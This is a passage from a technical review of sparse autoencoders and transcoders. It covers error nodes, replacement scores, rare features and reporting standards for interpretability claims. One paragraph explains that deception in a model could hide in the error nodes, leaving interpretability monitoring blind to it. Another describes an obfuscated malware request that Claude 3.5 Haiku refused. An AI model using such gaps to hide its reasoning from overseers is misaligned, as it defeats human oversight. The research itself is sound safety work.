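| Qwen3-8B, 360 strongest overall | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| Qwen3-8B, 10 strongest per layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Qwen3-8B, JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| *CLT-Forge*, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | not given | about 20–30% | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |

The JumpReLU transcoder reconstructed the activations worst but had a higher replacement score than the transcoder with 10 latents per layer. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its extra active latents, which provide more paths for influence. A replacement score can therefore rise without better reconstruction, and comparisons are hard to interpret unless the transcoders have the same number of active latents.

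The pooled rule shows how arbitrary a cut-off can be. It kept an average of about 14 latents per token in layer 16 but fewer than one in the last layer. Compared with keeping a fixed 10 latents in each layer, it reconstructed the last nine layers less well and the other 27 better. Whether the rule keeps a weak activation therefore depends on how many stronger ones there are in other layers, not just on whether its feature is present.

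The scores can also miss some of the error's influence. They treat attention patterns as fixed, so a discarded feature that affects only where the model attends adds nothing to them. The anecdote about "Mary" and "Martha" suggests weak activations may matter in this way. As in sparse feature circuits, opposing effects inside a single error node can also cancel, in this case before absolute values are taken.

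### Prompts that the graphs fail to explain

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they present are success cases, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The one-quarter figure is their own estimate of how often a graph was useful, so it can't be compared directly with a replacement score.

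Error nodes are sometimes clearly the reason a behavior can't be traced. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, using scrambled spelling and capitals, it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. Such text is unlike most of the transcoder's training data. Good average scores on ordinary text are therefore little evidence that a transcoder will work well on the unusual prompts that safety researchers care about.

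In other cases the reason for a gap is unclear. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, Lindsey and colleagues found latents for a planned rhyme word in about half of the poems. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or it may have done so with features the transcoder did not capture. Telling which would require a complete list of latents.

A latent can also matter because it is off, and an explanation that lists only active latents will miss it. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents for being unable to answer a question that are active by default until a familiar name suppresses them. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan omits these latents, and researchers found them by comparing it with a graph for an invented name, Michael Batkin. These latents' zero activations for Jordan aren't lost information, since the model itself turned the features off.

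Published graphs also leave out many active latents, because a full graph is too large to read. In one example, the default pruning left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70, while milder pruning left 236 nodes and a score of 0.87. The pruned latents count as error in these scores, although researchers could have labelled them. A low score for a pruned graph may therefore be due more to pruning for readability than to a fault in the dictionary.

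An attempt to explain GPT-2 small with ordinary SAEs did worse. A small team replicated the gradient-based method behind sparse feature circuits, which David Udell describes in a post on the forum LessWrong. They scored each latent by multiplying its strength by the gradient of the loss, kept the highest-scoring latents at each stage of the model, and calculated how these affected one another. They looked at the top latent just before the output on five prompts. It predicted the model's next token on only two, the closing bracket after "Copyright (C" and "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the".

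Even in those two cases, the earlier latents did not help. For each of the two top latents, two of the three strongest upstream influences had no clear meaning, and the third was the same latent for casual exclamations. Udell judged the attempt a failure because the connections did not explain the model's prediction, even when an individual latent made sense.

Udell attributes the failure to SAEs describing each layer separately, and expects cross-layer methods to do better. That is plausible given Anthropic's results, but the team did not run a cross-layer transcoder on the same prompts. They also did not measure the SAE error, so they could have missed the explanation because it was in the error or in latents they did not examine, or because the labels were poor. The experiment is good evidence against assuming that interpretable latents will form an interpretable circuit, but it provides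 little evidence about whether discarded activity caused the failure.

### Whether the remainder can or should disappear

Some of the remainder will probably disappear as dictionaries get larger. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah discusses an SAE that found 13 million features in a Claude model, including features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. But the model also had information about individual coffee shops and street intersections. Olah reasoned that each neighbourhood must have at least a hundred such places, so the model probably has at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE found. Better methods may extract more of them, but Olah thinks it may be effectively impossible to find features below a certain frequency.

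Such rare features are absent from the dictionary, not below a threshold. They may also contribute little to average error. Omitting a feature that appears at strength 3 on one token in a million adds only 0.000009 to the mean squared error, even if the feature determines the model's answer on that token. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* warns that the literature uses "dark matter" for several different quantities. Olah uses the term for features nobody has extracted, Engels and colleagues use it for the error vector, and Ameisen and colleagues use it for the mechanisms that their graphs do not reveal. A larger dictionary could reduce one of these without much affecting the others.

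Reconstruction improves slowly as SAEs get larger. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of latents reduced the unexplained variance by about 11%, and doubling the number of active latents reduced it by about 9%. If the trend for total latents continued, a dictionary 100 times as large would reduce the unexplained variance from 27% to 13%. However, they tested only a fourfold range, and Engels and colleagues found that a nonlinear part of the SAE error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew.

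A second possibility is that some of the remainder will never be sparse. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* proves that TopK, like an L1 penalty, loses a component spread evenly over many directions. With K active latents and k directions, TopK captures at most about K log k / k of the component's squared length. For 64 active latents and 4,096 directions, a direct calculation with Gaussian readings shows that it captures about 12%. The dictionary in this theorem already contains every direction, so the other 88% is below the cut-off, and adding latents for new features would not recover it.

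The theorem does not show that real models contain much variation of this kind. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* calls the dense component a proposed explanation and notes that nobody has established the source of the constant term in Gao and colleagues' fits. A signal also does not have to be sparse to get a latent, as *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* shows for signals active on many tokens.

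Even a complete sparse list could describe a model in the wrong terms. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint review by researchers from five organisations, discusses evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using its geometry. Attribution graphs for addition instead show many separate latents, each for a particular combination of inputs. These latents may give the right answer for every sum without showing the rule that connects the sums.

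Another objection is that complete reconstruction is the wrong target, because activations may contain structure that the model never uses. Suppose three neurons respond differently to the same input, but later layers use only the sum of their outputs. The activations vary in three dimensions, two of which have no effect. An SAE that discards those two has a large reconstruction error but omits nothing the model uses.

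Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, present some evidence that part of the structure transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. In Gemma 3 4B, they kept only the most active MLP neurons on each token and passed their combined output through a trained linear map. This gave a lower KL divergence from the original model than transcoders did, although it left much more variance unexplained. Adding further terms improved the reconstruction but not the KL divergence.

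The comparison favours the neurons, however, because the researchers trained the linear map partly to reduce KL, while transcoders normally train on reconstruction alone. A low average KL can also hide the loss of rare features. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder latent activated most strongly on the right phrase 76% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. Ameisen and colleagues reconstruct every layer's activations, rather than just the output, because they hope this makes the replacement model use the same mechanisms as the original. Some unused structure may be worth reconstructing as a safeguard, at least until researchers can tell which structure is unused.

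Many purposes may not require a complete decomposition. *The Circuits Research Landscape* argues that existing tools are imperfect but good enough to answer many important questions, and the Dallas example supports this. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" latents and activated "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for an intermediate step about the state, regardless of what else the error contains.

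A partial decomposition can show that a mechanism exists, but showing that one is absent is much harder because it requires a nearly exhaustive list of the model's mechanisms. If a researcher looks for signs of deception in a graph and finds none, the deception could be in the error nodes. Lindsey and colleagues say there is a significant chance that their method would miss safety-relevant computation, so a search that finds no problem should only modestly reduce concern that a model is dangerous.

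### What remedies do with the remainder

One remedy is to train the latents on their downstream effect, as end-to-end SAEs do, but the benefits depend on the measure. *The Circuits Research Landscape* reports that fine-tuning transcoders for GPT-2 in this way lowered the replacement model's KL, making its outputs more accurate, but did not improve the replacement score, which measures the share of the graph's influence that passes through latents. Latents trained this way may also produce the right output through a different mechanism from the original model's, so this training supports claims about behaviour better than claims about mechanisms.

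Another remedy is to adapt the model to the SAE by inserting the reconstruction and fine-tuning the later layers until they work well with it. If the model used to rely on a weak "garden" activation that the SAE discards, fine-tuning could make it rely on "shovel" instead. The remainder then stops mattering, but only for the adapted model. To make claims about the original model, a researcher would have to show that both models respond in the same way to changes in their latents, because fine-tuning may have removed the mechanism under study.

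A third approach sends part of the activation around the SAE through a dense side channel, as Delisle and Tan do with the first principal component. Some of the improvement could come from having one more number, so they also tested the SAE with 63 active latents plus the component, for the same total of 64. This preserved 68 to 80% of the improvement in reconstructing the rest of the activation for three models and over 99% for Qwen-2.5-7B. In the models other than Qwen, most of the error in the rest of the activation remained, since the full method had reduced it by only 0.8 to 4.9%.

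The side channel had a larger effect on which latents looked important. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on the same activations from different random starting points. Without the side channel, about 47 of the 50 most important latents in one GPT-2 SAE had no close match in another. Adding it raised the share of top latents with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. Even with the channel, only 44–68% of all latents in a dictionary had a match. If two training runs produce dictionaries that differ this much, neither can safely be called the list of features the model uses.

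A side channel can also carry too much. Skip transcoders add a linear connection from an MLP's input to its predicted output. In GPT-2, they reconstructed activations better than ordinary transcoders did, but their replacement scores were no better. *The Circuits Research Landscape* suggests that the connection may pass on errors from earlier layers. In an SAE, a channel wide enough to carry the whole activation would reduce the error to zero without explaining anything. Weak activations in such a channel reach the model but remain unlabelled, so the channel should be counted as part of the remainder when judging completeness.

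### What to report before claiming completeness

Good reconstruction in a single training run is not enough to show that a decomposition is complete. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tested 15 sparse dictionaries by using their latents to steer the model. One dictionary left only 3.2% of the variance unexplained and had latents that looked like the mechanism the researchers wanted. But steering worked with some dictionaries and not others, reconstruction quality did not predict which would work, and the differences between random starting points were larger than the effect.

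An author who claims only that the latents describe most of the variance should report:

- the unexplained variance both in total and outside any dominant direction, along with L0 and the type of text
- which tokens the measurement excludes (Zhuo and colleagues, for example, dropped tokens with extremely large activations, nearly all of them at the start of a text)
- how much the results vary over several training runs.

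To claim that the latents suffice for the model's behaviour, the author should add:

- the rise in loss and the KL divergence when all the described layers run without error nodes, rather than loss recovered alone
- results for individual prompts and for unusual text, because an average can hide complete failures, as it did in the subject–verb experiments
- the capacity of any dense side channel, and whether anyone has fine-tuned the model to fit the latents.

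A claim to have listed everything the model uses requires further tests of what the latents leave out:

- the share of influence that passes through error nodes, before and after pruning, and the number of prompts for which the explanation failed
- whether the original model and the replacement respond alike to the same changes, including changes several layers earlier
- the effect of restoring the silent latents together at refitted strengths, compared with restoring the same number of random directions and with restoring the whole error.
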